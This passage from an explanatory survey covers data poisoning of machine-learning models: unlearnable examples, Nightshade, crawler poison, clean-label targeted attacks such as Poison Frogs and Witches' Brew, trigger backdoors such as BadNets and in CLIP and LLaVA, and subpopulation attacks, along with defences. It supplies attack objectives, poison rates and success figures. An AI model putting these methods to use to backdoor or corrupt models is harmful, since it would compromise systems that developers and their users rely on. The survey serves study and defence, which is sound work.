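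However, the higher figures overstate the attack's effect. The poison images could contain pixel values outside the range of real images. When the researchers clipped them to that range, the MNIST network's accuracy loss at 3% poisoning fell from 9.55 points to 5.87, and a defence that removes training examples with unusual gradients reduced it to 4.36. Neural networks can also tolerate many mislabelled examples. In the 2022 experiments, adding as many mislabelled MNIST images as there were clean ones lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points, which fits Zhao and colleagues' point about memorisation.

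### Unlearnable examples

People who post photos online may want to make them useless for training without spoiling them for human viewers. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to do this in *Unlearnable Examples*, giving the unauthorised training of commercial face-recognition models as a motive. They call the data owner the "defender", but the owner is technically carrying out an availability attack, since the aim is a model that performs badly on ordinary inputs. It differs from other availability attacks in that the person poisoning the data, rather than the person training the model, has a right to it.

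The method adds noise δ to each image, changing no pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, which people generally can't see. One might expect the best noise to be whatever makes the image hardest to classify. Huang and colleagues found that such noise did not prevent learning when every image had its own, and did the opposite, choosing noise that makes the image as easy as possible:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta,\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

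The owner trains a stand-in network for a few steps, adjusts the noise to lower the network's loss, and repeats both steps until the network classifies nearly all the noisy images correctly. Training moves parameters in proportion to the gradient of the loss, so an image whose loss is already close to zero has almost no influence on them. The noise can also be the same for every image in a class. It then works as an invisible label, and a network can reduce its training loss by learning to detect the label without learning what a dog or a lorry looks like. Ordinary photographs lack this label, so the network does badly on them.

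A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images was 94.77% accurate. Accuracy fell to 19.93% when each training image had its own noise, and to 16.42% when all the images in a class shared the same noise. Guessing would give 10%. The noise also worked on networks of other designs, which matters because the owner of the images won't know which network the developer will use. Random noise fixed for each class also lowered accuracy, but a developer could avoid this by stopping training early, before the network came to rely on the noise.

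All these results are for datasets in which every training image carried the noise. Lu and colleagues later varied the share, using the individual noise and the same kind of network:

| Share of images with noise | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean test images | 94.95% | 94.38% | 93.10% | 91.90% | 86.85% | 19.93% |

Accuracy collapses only when more than 80% of the training images are poisoned. The shortcut doesn't help classify the remaining clean images, so the network has to learn real features to lower its loss on them, and those features also work on the test images. Even the 8-point drop in accuracy at 80% may come from having fewer useful images rather than from sabotage. A network trained on only the clean fifth of the images would also be less accurate, and adding noisy images that teach it nothing would change little.

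By comparison, adding 3% poison with gradient cancelling lowered the accuracy of the same kind of network by 13.73 points. The gap arises because an attacker using gradient cancelling can change the images drastically and takes account of the clean data they must counteract, whereas the owner has to keep the pictures looking normal and may know nothing about the rest of the dataset. When Lu and colleagues used images with Huang's noise as the 3% poison in an ordinary attack, accuracy fell by only 0.19 points. Yu and Sakuma were still trying to explain the noise's weakness in 2025.

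Unlearnable noise added by one photographer among millions will not damage the model. It may still keep that photographer's pictures from contributing much, which is enough for some owners. The noise could give stronger protection to someone who controls every available picture of a particular face, because the developer would have no clean examples of it, but a single photograph taken by a friend would weaken that protection.

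The protection also depends on how the developer trains. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that a model can learn from images carrying Huang's noise through adversarial training, a method originally meant to make classifiers resist disguised inputs. Before each step, the developer slightly changes the images in whatever way raises the loss most, then trains on the changed versions. These changes can counteract the noise, so it no longer reliably makes the images easy to classify. The paper proposes choosing noise that keeps the loss low even after the developer makes these changes.

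A developer could respond to that noise with another training method, and has the advantage of moving second. Huang and colleagues assume that owners cannot alter their images after publishing them, but a developer can keep the images and try new methods for years. Lu and colleagues mention a 2022 criticism by Radiya-Dixit and others that unlearnable examples offer "a false sense of security". The criticism seems fair for anyone who wants lasting privacy, though the noise may still make unauthorised training slower and more expensive.

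### Nightshade and single concepts

Artists have a similar aim with image generators, but they cannot alter most of the images that a generator learns from. *Nightshade* (2023) gets round this by attacking one concept at a time. For example, an artist can make barely visible changes to pictures of dogs that cause a model trained on them to produce something else when a user asks for a dog. A generator may learn from an enormous number of images, but far fewer of them relate to any one concept, so the artist has less clean data to outweigh. The spammer in the SpamBayes example had the same advantage with a rare surname.

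Nightshade resembles a subpopulation attack more than an attempt to lower accuracy everywhere, because its harm is meant to fall on one group of prompts. But it has the same purpose as unlearnable examples, which is to make unauthorised training less worthwhile. The researchers hope that tools like it will encourage developers to negotiate licences for training data. For that, developers need only believe that scraped images are risky enough to be worth paying to avoid. This is much easier to achieve than ruining a model, but it also depends on developers being unable to filter out the poisoned images cheaply.

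### Poison for web crawlers

Some recent projects target language models in general. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers, the programs that collect text for training, to a practically endless supply of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The project is unusually frank about the goal of this availability attack. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project describes machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

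Landymore reports no measured effect of the project on any model and writes that it remains to be seen how many sites will take part and whether AI companies can easily remove the data. The experiments on image classifiers give some reason to doubt that the project will work, since its buggy code would have to compete with a great deal of working code, but those experiments did not involve language models. A proper test would train one model with the project's pages and another on the same data without them, then compare how well the two write code.

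Other tools mainly waste a crawler's time. Nepenthes leads crawlers into an endless maze of linked pages filled with meaningless text, and Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth sends them through AI-generated pages. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?* ("How does AI poisoning work?"), an undated Russian summary of a MakeUseOf article, counts both as AI poisoning. But such a tool can succeed without changing any model if it makes crawling the site too expensive. Rambler also says that nobody can prove AI poisons are broadly effective, because most large AI companies rarely discuss them and their staff clean the data before training. The summary is a weak source for technical details, but outsiders can't measure an effect on a model without knowing what data it was trained on.

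A Reddit group that spreads false stories for AI systems to pick up has had a more visible success, though it is poor evidence of data poisoning. The group had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the search engine's AI summary stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies after catching it from J.D. Vance, whose death from rabies is a favourite invention of the group. The summary combined information from several sources, so the false posts could have reached it through the search results without any model having trained on them.

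## One chosen input, or any input with a trigger

Many attackers, like the focused attacker who blocked a single e-mail in SpamBayes, want a model to make one kind of mistake and otherwise work well. Researchers have developed two main attacks of this sort against image classifiers. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one photograph, which the attacker leaves unmodified, and a backdoor attack makes it misclassify any photograph with a trigger. Either attack can succeed by poisoning well under 1% of the training data, whereas poisoning 3% lowers overall accuracy only modestly.

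### Poison Frogs: a correctly labelled image that moves the boundary

The easiest way to make a network misclassify a particular photograph is to add that photograph to the training data with the wrong label. This fails if people check the labels. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed how to cause the same error with images whose labels are correct.

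A neural network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer classifies the photograph by drawing a linear boundary between lists of features. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier of dogs and fish to call a certain fish x₀ a dog. The attacker takes a photograph b of a dog and looks for an image p that still looks like b but has almost the same features as the fish:

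$$p=\arg\min_x\;\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_0)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

Here φ(x) stands for the features of x. The first term is small when the poison's features are close to the fish's, the second is small when the poison looks like the dog, and β sets the balance between them. The attacker starts from b and alternates between a small step that brings the features closer to the fish's and a small step that brings the pixels back towards b.

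Anyone who labels the poison will call it a dog because it looks like one. But its features are those of a fish, so training has to shift the boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The real fish has nearly the same features and isn't in the training data, so training doesn't keep it on the fish side, and the shift usually puts it on the dog side too.

This works best in transfer learning, where a developer takes a network that somebody else trained, keeps its feature layers fixed and trains only a new last layer. Shafahi and colleagues did this with InceptionV3, a public image network, using 900 dogs, 900 fish and one poison image. They repeated the attack for each of 1,099 test photographs and it worked every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Test accuracy was 99.5% before the attack and fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The perfect success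 rate partly reflects the small dataset. The last layer had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. The attacker also knew the feature layers, which is plausible because many developers reuse the same public networks.

The attack is much harder when the developer retrains every layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small network already trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. A single poisoned frog image failed to make the network classify the target airplane as a frog. Training changed the earlier layers so that the poison's features moved back among those of other frogs, while the airplane's features stayed among those of other airplanes.

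To prevent this separation, the attackers blended a faint copy of the target, at up to 30% opacity, into many different base images. With 50 such poisons, about 0.1% of the training set, they made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. Here, retraining pulled the target's features across the boundary, along with those of the poison images, while the boundary itself hardly moved. Unusual targets were easier to attack. The attack worked on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the clean network was least sure of, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones.

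### Witches' Brew: imitating a mislabelled photograph

In both Poison Frogs experiments, the network had learned its features before the attacker made the poison. The method has little effect on a deep network trained from scratch, meaning from random parameters, because the attacker cannot know what features it will learn. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) tried the Poison Frogs objective on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, and it succeeded 1.25% of the time. *MetaPoison* (2020) had already reported the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch. It optimises the poison by simulating a few steps of the victim's training, which is slow. Geiping and colleagues estimated that poisoning ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, would take over 500 days of processor time with this method.

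Their own attack starts from the mislabelled photograph that the attacker would like to add but can't. If x₀ were in the training data with the attacker's label y′, each training step on it would move the parameters against the gradient

$$g_0=\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_0,\theta),\,y'\big)$$

The attacker therefore looks for correctly labelled images that produce a similar gradient. To have an otter classified as a Labrador, for example, the attacker takes P photographs of Labradors and adds a small change δᵢ to each one. Their combined gradient is

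$$g_P=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The lengths of these gradients vary greatly during training, so the attack matches only their directions. It chooses the changes δᵢ to minimise

$$1-\frac{\langle g_0,\,g_P\rangle}{\|g_0\|\,\|g_P\|}$$

which is zero when the two gradients point the same way. The developer's training on Labradors then has much the same effect as training on an otter labelled "Labrador". The attacker computes all this on one network that is already trained, with θ held fixed, and doesn't need the rest of the training data.

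The victim's network will pass through many other values of θ during training, and the gradients may not match there. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the angle between the attacker's gradient and the training gradient stays clearly below 90 degrees, and the training steps are small enough, each step also lowers the attacker's loss. They couldn't guarantee that the angle would stay below 90 degrees, but on average it did throughout the training of a poisoned ResNet-18. In a clean network the average angle soon rose above 90 degrees, so ordinary training tended to raise the attacker's loss.

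Developers usually train on randomly shifted, cropped and mirrored copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. The rate recovered to 91.25% when the attackers applied the same random changes while optimising the poison.

On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the images, or somewhat over 500, compromised a ResNet-18 trained from scratch in eight of ten attempts. No pixel changed by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, and preparing the poison took less than four hours of processor time. The attack was tested on only ten targets, with one training run each, so the true success rate could be quite different from 80%.

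The attack is also less reliable when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network. In a benchmark of 100 CIFAR-10 attacks with smaller pixel changes, poison made for a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18s but only 8% of the time against VGG11s, which have a different design. Preparing the poison with six networks of three designs raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model of undisclosed design. The attacker's label was the top answer in one of five runs and among the top five in all of them, but the test used a single target and larger pixel changes.

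### BadNets: stamped and relabelled images

A backdoor attacker who can change labels needs no optimisation. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an attack in which the attacker copies some of the training images, stamps a small pattern on the copies, changes their labels and adds them to the training set. The network learns to associate the pattern with the new label.

They first tried this on MNIST digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. That corner is always dark in MNIST images, so no clean digit would set off the backdoor. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.91% of the triggered digits got the attacker's label. In another version, the trigger made the network classify each digit as the next one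 up, such as a 3 as a 4. This worked on over 99% of triggered images, and the network made slightly fewer errors on clean digits than the unpoisoned one.

The second experiment used 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The attackers added a trigger to images of stop signs and relabelled them as speed limits.

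| | Unpoisoned network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signs of all classes classified correctly | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Clean speed-limit signs classified correctly | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits | not reported | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

The networks became noticeably worse at speed-limit signs, by 12 points for the bomb, even though average accuracy barely fell. A customer who checked each class separately might have noticed. Covering part of the sign does not fully explain the high success rates, since an unpoisoned network still correctly classified 81.3% of stop signs with a yellow square. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the poisoned network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

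They then took a poisoned network trained on American signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as a developer might after downloading it. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A network retrained from an unpoisoned American one scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the backdoor had survived but was much weaker.

BadNets is only partly a data-poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues assumed a customer who pays someone else to train a network, so their attacker runs the training and can change its settings, as they had to for some of the digit attacks. They also used a lot of poison, and reported that the digit attack succeeded even when stamped images made up only 10% of the training set.

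### How few examples a backdoor needs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who can add a few labelled images but knows nothing about the network or the other training data. The attacker wants a face-recognition system, trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, to mistake someone else for a particular person, such as an employee with access to a building.

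A picture of purple sunglasses was pasted onto 57 training faces, all labelled as the target person. The model then misidentified about 90% of other faces with the same sunglasses as that person. Accuracy on clean faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% without poison. Different glasses did not trigger the backdoor.

The attack is less surprising than it seems from the 57 images' share of the training set, which is only about 0.01%. The average person in the dataset has fewer than 500 images, so the poison would typically make up over a tenth of the images labelled with the target's name. The system also has few other images of people in those purple sunglasses to learn from.

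The attacker can make the trigger fainter in training than in use. Chen and colleagues blended the sunglasses into the training faces at 20% opacity, which is hard to see, and 57 images still gave a success rate above 90% when the test faces had the sunglasses at full strength. The success rate depended heavily on the trigger. With large black-framed glasses, which cover less of the face, 57 images gave a success rate of only 7.25%. The group also blended a Hello Kitty picture into whole photographs, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses this trigger as a standard comparison.

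### What the attacker must do after training

A targeted attacker has nothing left to do once the developer has trained the network, so the attack suits inputs that belong to someone else. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's e-mail. A backdoor would be useless because the retailer cannot put a trigger in the competitor's messages. Shafahi and colleagues also mention staffed security desks, where a guard could stop a visitor from wearing an accessory as a trigger.

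To target one chosen input, the attacker must know it before training. Geiping and colleagues imagine a smuggler who wants a scanner to classify one piece of luggage as safe. The smuggler needs an image of that suitcase in advance, and the scanner's image on the day will differ a little because of the suitcase's angle and contents. Their main experiments test the network on exactly the image for which they optimised the poison, so the results are probably better than the smuggler would get. A smuggler who later changes suitcases must make new poison and wait for the developer to retrain.

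A backdoor attacker can choose the input long after training, use the trigger repeatedly and share it with others. But someone must put the trigger on each input, and a real object may not work as well as an edited image. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends in real sunglasses from five angles. For each friend, they trained a system on poison that included photographs of the other four. Two of the friends passed as the target in every photograph with 40 poisoned images, while the other three still failed in some photographs with 200.

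Much of the apparently large difference in difficulty between the two goals comes from the rule that labels must be correct. A backdoor can be made with a stamp and a new label, while Witches' Brew, which follows that rule, takes a fair amount of mathematics. A targeted attacker who may mislabel images can add the target itself to the training data with the wrong label, and backdoors get harder when the attacker may not mislabel anything. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark that Geiping and colleagues used, two clean-label backdoor methods succeeded at most 4% of the time. Researchers are still working on such attacks, and *CBV* (2026) proposes using image generators to make natural-looking poison for models that handle both pictures and text.

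### Why accuracy tests miss both attacks

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a targeted attack that changes the answer for one of them lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Usually the target won't be in the test set at all. A backdoor could affect every image with a trigger, but the test set contains none. A larger test set of ordinary photographs doesn't help in either case, because the attacker has tried not to change how the model classifies them. Zhu (2019) makes the same point about targeted attacks in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*.

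Defences that look for harmful training examples by their effect on accuracy fail for the same reason. RONI, the SpamBayes defence, caught dictionary attacks but few focused ones, and Shafahi and colleagues expect it to miss their attack too. Chen and colleagues removed the 5% of training images furthest from the average image, but none of those images were poisoned. Geiping and colleagues found that filters did little better than guessing against gradient matching. Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one example, worked, but pushing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by over 20 points.

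An attacker may also exploit the developer's reliance on test scores. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes poisoned training data that plants a backdoor and also raises the model's score on a published benchmark, and reports achieving both on three tasks. A developer who compared models trained with and without this data would have a reason to keep it.

### Whether a backdoor is a targeted attack

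Authors disagree about which attacks are "targeted", mainly because they contrast the word with different things. Chen and colleagues put it in their title to distinguish backdoors from attacks that lower overall accuracy. Gu and colleagues call a backdoor targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. Geiping and colleagues use the word for attacks on unmodified inputs, but also describe their own attack as a backdoor that only one image triggers.

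One of Chen and colleagues' experiments is hard to classify. They added slight random noise to one person's photograph, put five such copies in the training data under another person's name, and repeated this with ten different photographs. In all ten cases, the system misidentified the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies of it. Chen and colleagues call this a backdoor with the photograph as its "key". But the attack needs no added trigger, and the attacker must choose the photograph in advance, so by the narrow definition it is a targeted attack with false labels.

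The distinction is still useful for deciding what to protect. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out backdoors because their difficulty depends largely on the trigger, whereas the difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the input. A developer can work out which inputs are most at risk from a targeted attack, but can learn little about backdoors this way.

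### Image models in 2025 and 2026

In a paper revised in September 2026, Xu and colleagues tested gradient matching far more thoroughly than its inventors had. They attacked 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, trying to get each one classified as each of the nine other classes, and trained eight networks for every attack. With 1% poison, the average success rate was 78.94%. Success varied widely between attacks, with 58.67% working on all eight networks and 17.44% working less than 40% of the time.

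The difference depends largely on how easily a clean network classifies the photograph. Xu and colleagues train M clean networks for N passes through the data and record how often they get the photograph right:

$$\mathrm{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f_{m,n}(x_0)=y_0\big]$$

Here y₀ is the correct label and f_{m,n} is network m after pass n. The attack succeeded 93.83% of the time on photographs with low scores. The rate fell to as low as 47.28% on photographs with high scores for some of the attacker's chosen classes. The paper also measures the smallest single training step that would make a clean network give each wrong answer, to see which wrong class is easiest to induce.

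Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by their success on the photographs that are hardest to attack, instead of by their average success. That suits an attacker who needs one particular photograph misclassified, but an attacker with several to choose from can pick the easiest, and then even the average understates the danger. Xu and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the training data and the network's design.

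Newer image models often learn from pictures and captions collected from the web. Nobody labels these by hand, so the attacker no longer has to keep labels correct. CLIP, a widely used method of this kind, trains one network for images and another for text so that each picture's features match those of its caption. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes a targeted attack that pairs the chosen photograph with many captions naming the wrong thing. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), an attack on a single image stopped improving after 35 poisoned texts.

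Huang, Erfani and colleagues also cite a 2022 finding that a backdoor in CLIP needs only 0.01% of the training data, and say that ordinary classifiers generally need 1–10%. This probably overstates the difference, since Chen and colleagues' backdoor triggered by sunglasses also needed about 0.01%. Huang's team found that poisoned images were easy to detect because their features had unusually few close neighbours. Standard methods for finding such outliers could clean a dataset of millions of images in 15 minutes on four processors. The team also found a backdoor that nobody had planted, in a public dataset and in a popular model trained on it.

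Results for other newer models are less reassuring. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that defences developed for convolutional networks, the older design used in most of these experiments, work much less well on vision transformers. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about pictures. Several image triggers worked poorly when 1% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, but all worked reliably at about 5%. The model's performance on clean inputs varied considerably between triggers, so an ordinary accuracy test might reveal some of these backdoors.

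## Harming one group of inputs

An attacker may want a model to fail on a whole group of inputs, including examples nobody has seen yet. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe how to do this without a trigger or advance knowledge of the inputs. Their attacker might, for example, want a self-driving car to misread one kind of street sign but read other signs as well as before. As with Nightshade, the attack can use few poisoned examples because they compete mainly with the clean examples of one group.

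### Target damage and collateral damage

The attacker describes the group with a filter F, a function that equals 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others. Let f_D be the classifier that results from training on the clean data D, and f_{D∪P} the one that results when the attacker adds the poison P. The attack then has two effects:

$$\text{Target}=\Pr[f_{D\cup P}(x)\ne y\mid F(x)=1]-\Pr[f_D(x)\ne y\mid F(x)=1]$$

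$$\text{Collateral}=\Pr[f_{D\cup P}(x)\ne y\mid F(x)=0]-\Pr[f_D(x)\ne y\mid F(x)=0]$$

Target damage is the rise in the error rate inside the group, and collateral damage is the rise outside it. The attacker wants large target damage and collateral damage close to zero. The attack is a targeted attack if the filter selects a single input, and an availability attack if it selects every input. Jagielski and colleagues measure both kinds of damage on test data the attacker has never seen.

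Suppose a test set has 10,000 inputs and the group makes up 1% of them. An unpoisoned classifier gets all 100 members of the group right, along with 9,405 of the other 9,900, so its overall accuracy is 95.05%. If the attack halves accuracy in the group and changes nothing else, the classifier gets 50 fewer inputs right and its overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, to 94.55%. A developer would probably not notice the drop, especially without an unpoisoned model for comparison.

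In general, if the group's share of inputs is w, overall accuracy falls by

$$w\cdot\text{Target}+(1-w)\cdot\text{Collateral}$$

so a little collateral damage can matter more than a lot of target damage. With collateral damage of 1.4 points, which is typical of the experiments below, overall accuracy in the example would fall by about 1.9 points. Nearly three quarters of that would come from inputs the attacker never meant to harm.

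### Choosing a group and poisoning it

Jagielski and colleagues choose groups in two ways. FeatureMatch selects every input with a given combination of annotations, such as the age and race of the person in a photograph. ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker trains a network on similar data, takes the features that its last layer computes for each input and compresses them to ten numbers. The attacker then runs k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into clusters around central points. A new input belongs to the group if its features are closer to the chosen cluster's centre than to any other cluster's.

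The attacker then takes examples of the group from their own data, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. If the training set contains m clean examples of the group, the attacker adds αm poisoned ones. With α = 1, wrong labels are as common as right ones within the group, even if the poisoned examples make up well under 1% of the whole dataset.

This simple method keeps collateral damage low only if the network can tell the group apart from other inputs, which is why the attackers cluster inputs by the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, average target damage for the five worst-hit clusters was 18.7 points when they clustered by raw pixels and 32.7 points when they clustered by last-layer features. A targeted attack also works better on inputs from the same cluster. When the attackers used the gradient-matching method from *Witches' Brew* on 30 photographs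 at once, it succeeded on 13.4% of them if they came from a single cluster and 7.2% if they were chosen at random from a single class.

### How much damage the attack does

The experiments covered CIFAR-10 photographs, UTKFace portraits that the model classifies by gender, film reviews from IMDB that it classifies as positive or negative, and census records from UCI Adult, for which it predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. The table gives results for ClusterMatch, with damage in percentage points averaged over the five worst-hit groups:

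| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Target damage, α = 0.5 | Target damage, α = 1 | Target damage, α = 2 | Collateral damage, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 86.3% | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16 | 96.3% | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| UCI Adult, small network | 83.7% | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |
| IMDB, BERT | 91.3% | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |

In one CIFAR-10 case, 126 poisoned images, about 0.5% of the training set, raised one group's error rate by 74 percentage points. On UTKFace, 29 poisoned portraits raised one group's error rate by 50 percentage points.

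These figures describe the most vulnerable groups, which the researchers selected after seeing the results. A CIFAR-10 cluster has only about 100 test images on average, so some of the highest figures are probably partly due to chance. An attacker could find a vulnerable group by testing attacks on similar data, but someone who wants to harm a particular group is limited to the damage possible in that group.

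Groups that people would recognise were often harder to harm. With α = 1 on UCI Adult, FeatureMatch did 21 points of damage to its five worst-hit groups, compared with 34.3 for ClusterMatch. Damage also varied widely between groups. On UTKFace, accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60, but by only 15.2 points for white people aged 30 to 45. The 40-point drop was the same at all three values of α, which suggests that the older group had only a few test photographs. Other researchers have used poison specifically to widen such gaps.

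The attacker also benefits from knowing the design of the victim's network. When the attackers chose CIFAR-10 clusters using a ResNet-50 and the victim trained a VGG-16, damage to the five worst-hit groups fell from 61.6 points to 15.7. Against a UTKFace model in which only the last layer was trainable, optimising the poison images raised average damage across ten groups from 8.4 points to 38.6, but took over five hours per attack. An approximation that took 40 seconds caused 15.5 points of damage. Against a fully trainable network, the approximation did worse than plain label flipping.

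### Why some groups resist

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, looked for the cause of this spread by attacking thousands of groups in UCI Adult, such as women in clerical jobs who earn $50,000 or less. They measured how much poison it took to make a linear SVM misclassify half of each group. For 1,602 of the 4,338 groups, the SVM did so without any poison, and the amount needed for the other 2,736 varied greatly.

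A model that gets at least half the group wrong but otherwise fits the clean data as well as possible helped predict how much poison an attacker needed. The group's size and the clean model's accuracy on it did not. If this model's loss on the clean data is only slightly higher than the unpoisoned model's, the attack is easy, because a little poison can outweigh the clean examples. If every such model also misclassifies many people outside the group, their examples raise the loss and the attacker needs more poison.

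The amount of poison an attack needs is hard to guess from a description of the target group. Among women in clerical jobs, attacking those whom the census lists as "unmarried" took poison equal to 2% of the clean dataset, while attacking those listed as "not in family" took 7%. The two groups were of similar size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. An attacker targeting a particular group would therefore have to test the attack to know whether they could add enough poison, and a developer cannot assume that the smallest groups are the ones at risk.

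### The argument that some attacks are impossible to defend against

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learning algorithms cannot resist a subpopulation attack. Their proof assumes k separate groups of data and only two possible labels. The learner can identify each input's group and gives every member of a group the same label. They call the learner *locally dependent* because it chooses that label using only the group's own training examples. It picks whichever label is more common among those examples, since that minimises its errors.

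With n training examples in k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k examples. The attacker copies every example in that group, reverses the labels on the copies and adds them to the dataset. The group now has equally many examples of each label. The dataset would look the same if the attacker had supplied the other half, so the learner can only guess which half is genuine. One more poisoned example gives the wrong label a majority.

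The attack needs fewer poisoned examples when the groups differ in size. Suppose 1,000 examples are drawn from a distribution with five groups, the smallest of which makes up 1%. The general limit is 200 poisoned examples, but 20 are enough in over 99% of random samples, because the smallest group will rarely have more than 20 honest examples.

The proof holds only if the learner has no other source of information. A person who knows the correct labels, or a carefully checked set of examples from the group, would break the tie. The researchers mention this solution but note that the developer would need to know which groups to check.

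Real networks also aren't strictly locally dependent, because examples from one group affect predictions in others. This can protect a group. The theory predicts 0% accuracy for a group with two wrong labels for every right one, but no group in the experiments fell that far. It can also make things worse. A strictly local learner would be safe as long as honest labels were in the majority, but one CIFAR-10 group lost 42.6 points with α = 0.5. The theorem is best read as a warning that no automatic filter can recover the truth about a group once most of the evidence about it is false. It has little bearing on attackers who supply less than half of that evidence.

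### Defences in practice

Jagielski and colleagues tested four existing defences. TRIM trains a model, drops the examples with the highest loss and repeats the process. SEVER does the same with examples whose gradients are unusual. The researchers told both defences exactly how many poisoned examples to remove, which a real developer would not know. In the four worst-hit UTKFace groups at α = 2, target damage changed as follows, in percentage points:

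| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM can backfire because it treats high loss as a sign of poison. Once the model has learned the wrong label for a group, the clean examples from that group have high loss, so TRIM removes them and leaves the poison.

The other two defences, activation clustering and spectral signatures, look for backdoor poison among a network's internal features. On UTKFace, activation clustering found all the poison but removed enough clean data to shrink the training set by a quarter. Target damage fell only from 22.2 points to 18.8, and accuracy outside the group dropped by 3.8 points. Spectral signatures found less than half the poison, and target damage rose to 29 points. On IMDB, neither defence reduced a 50.6-point loss by more than three points.

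A later defence did better but reduced accuracy on groups that nobody had attacked. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested EPIc, which removes training examples whose gradients are unlike those of any others. They used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which water birds on land are rare, and poisoned 2% of the training set in a subpopulation attack on a common group. EPIc prevented almost all of the damage, but it also removed water birds on land about as readily as poison, because both look like outliers. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 55.3%, compared with 59.1% when the researchers stopped EPIc from removing rare examples. In a backdoor experiment on celebrity portraits, the gap was 14 points. For this reason, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends checking how often a filter rejects legitimate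 examples within each subgroup.

Methods meant to help rare groups have the opposite problem. Just Train Twice trains a model, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the model got wrong. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that the method gave extra weight to 98% of the poison in the same subpopulation attack. The attacked group's accuracy fell by 31.4%, compared with 0.8% when they kept the poison out of the reweighted examples. Overall accuracy fell from 90.8% to 66.0%, so a developer would almost certainly have noticed this attack.

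### Whether larger models are easier to harm

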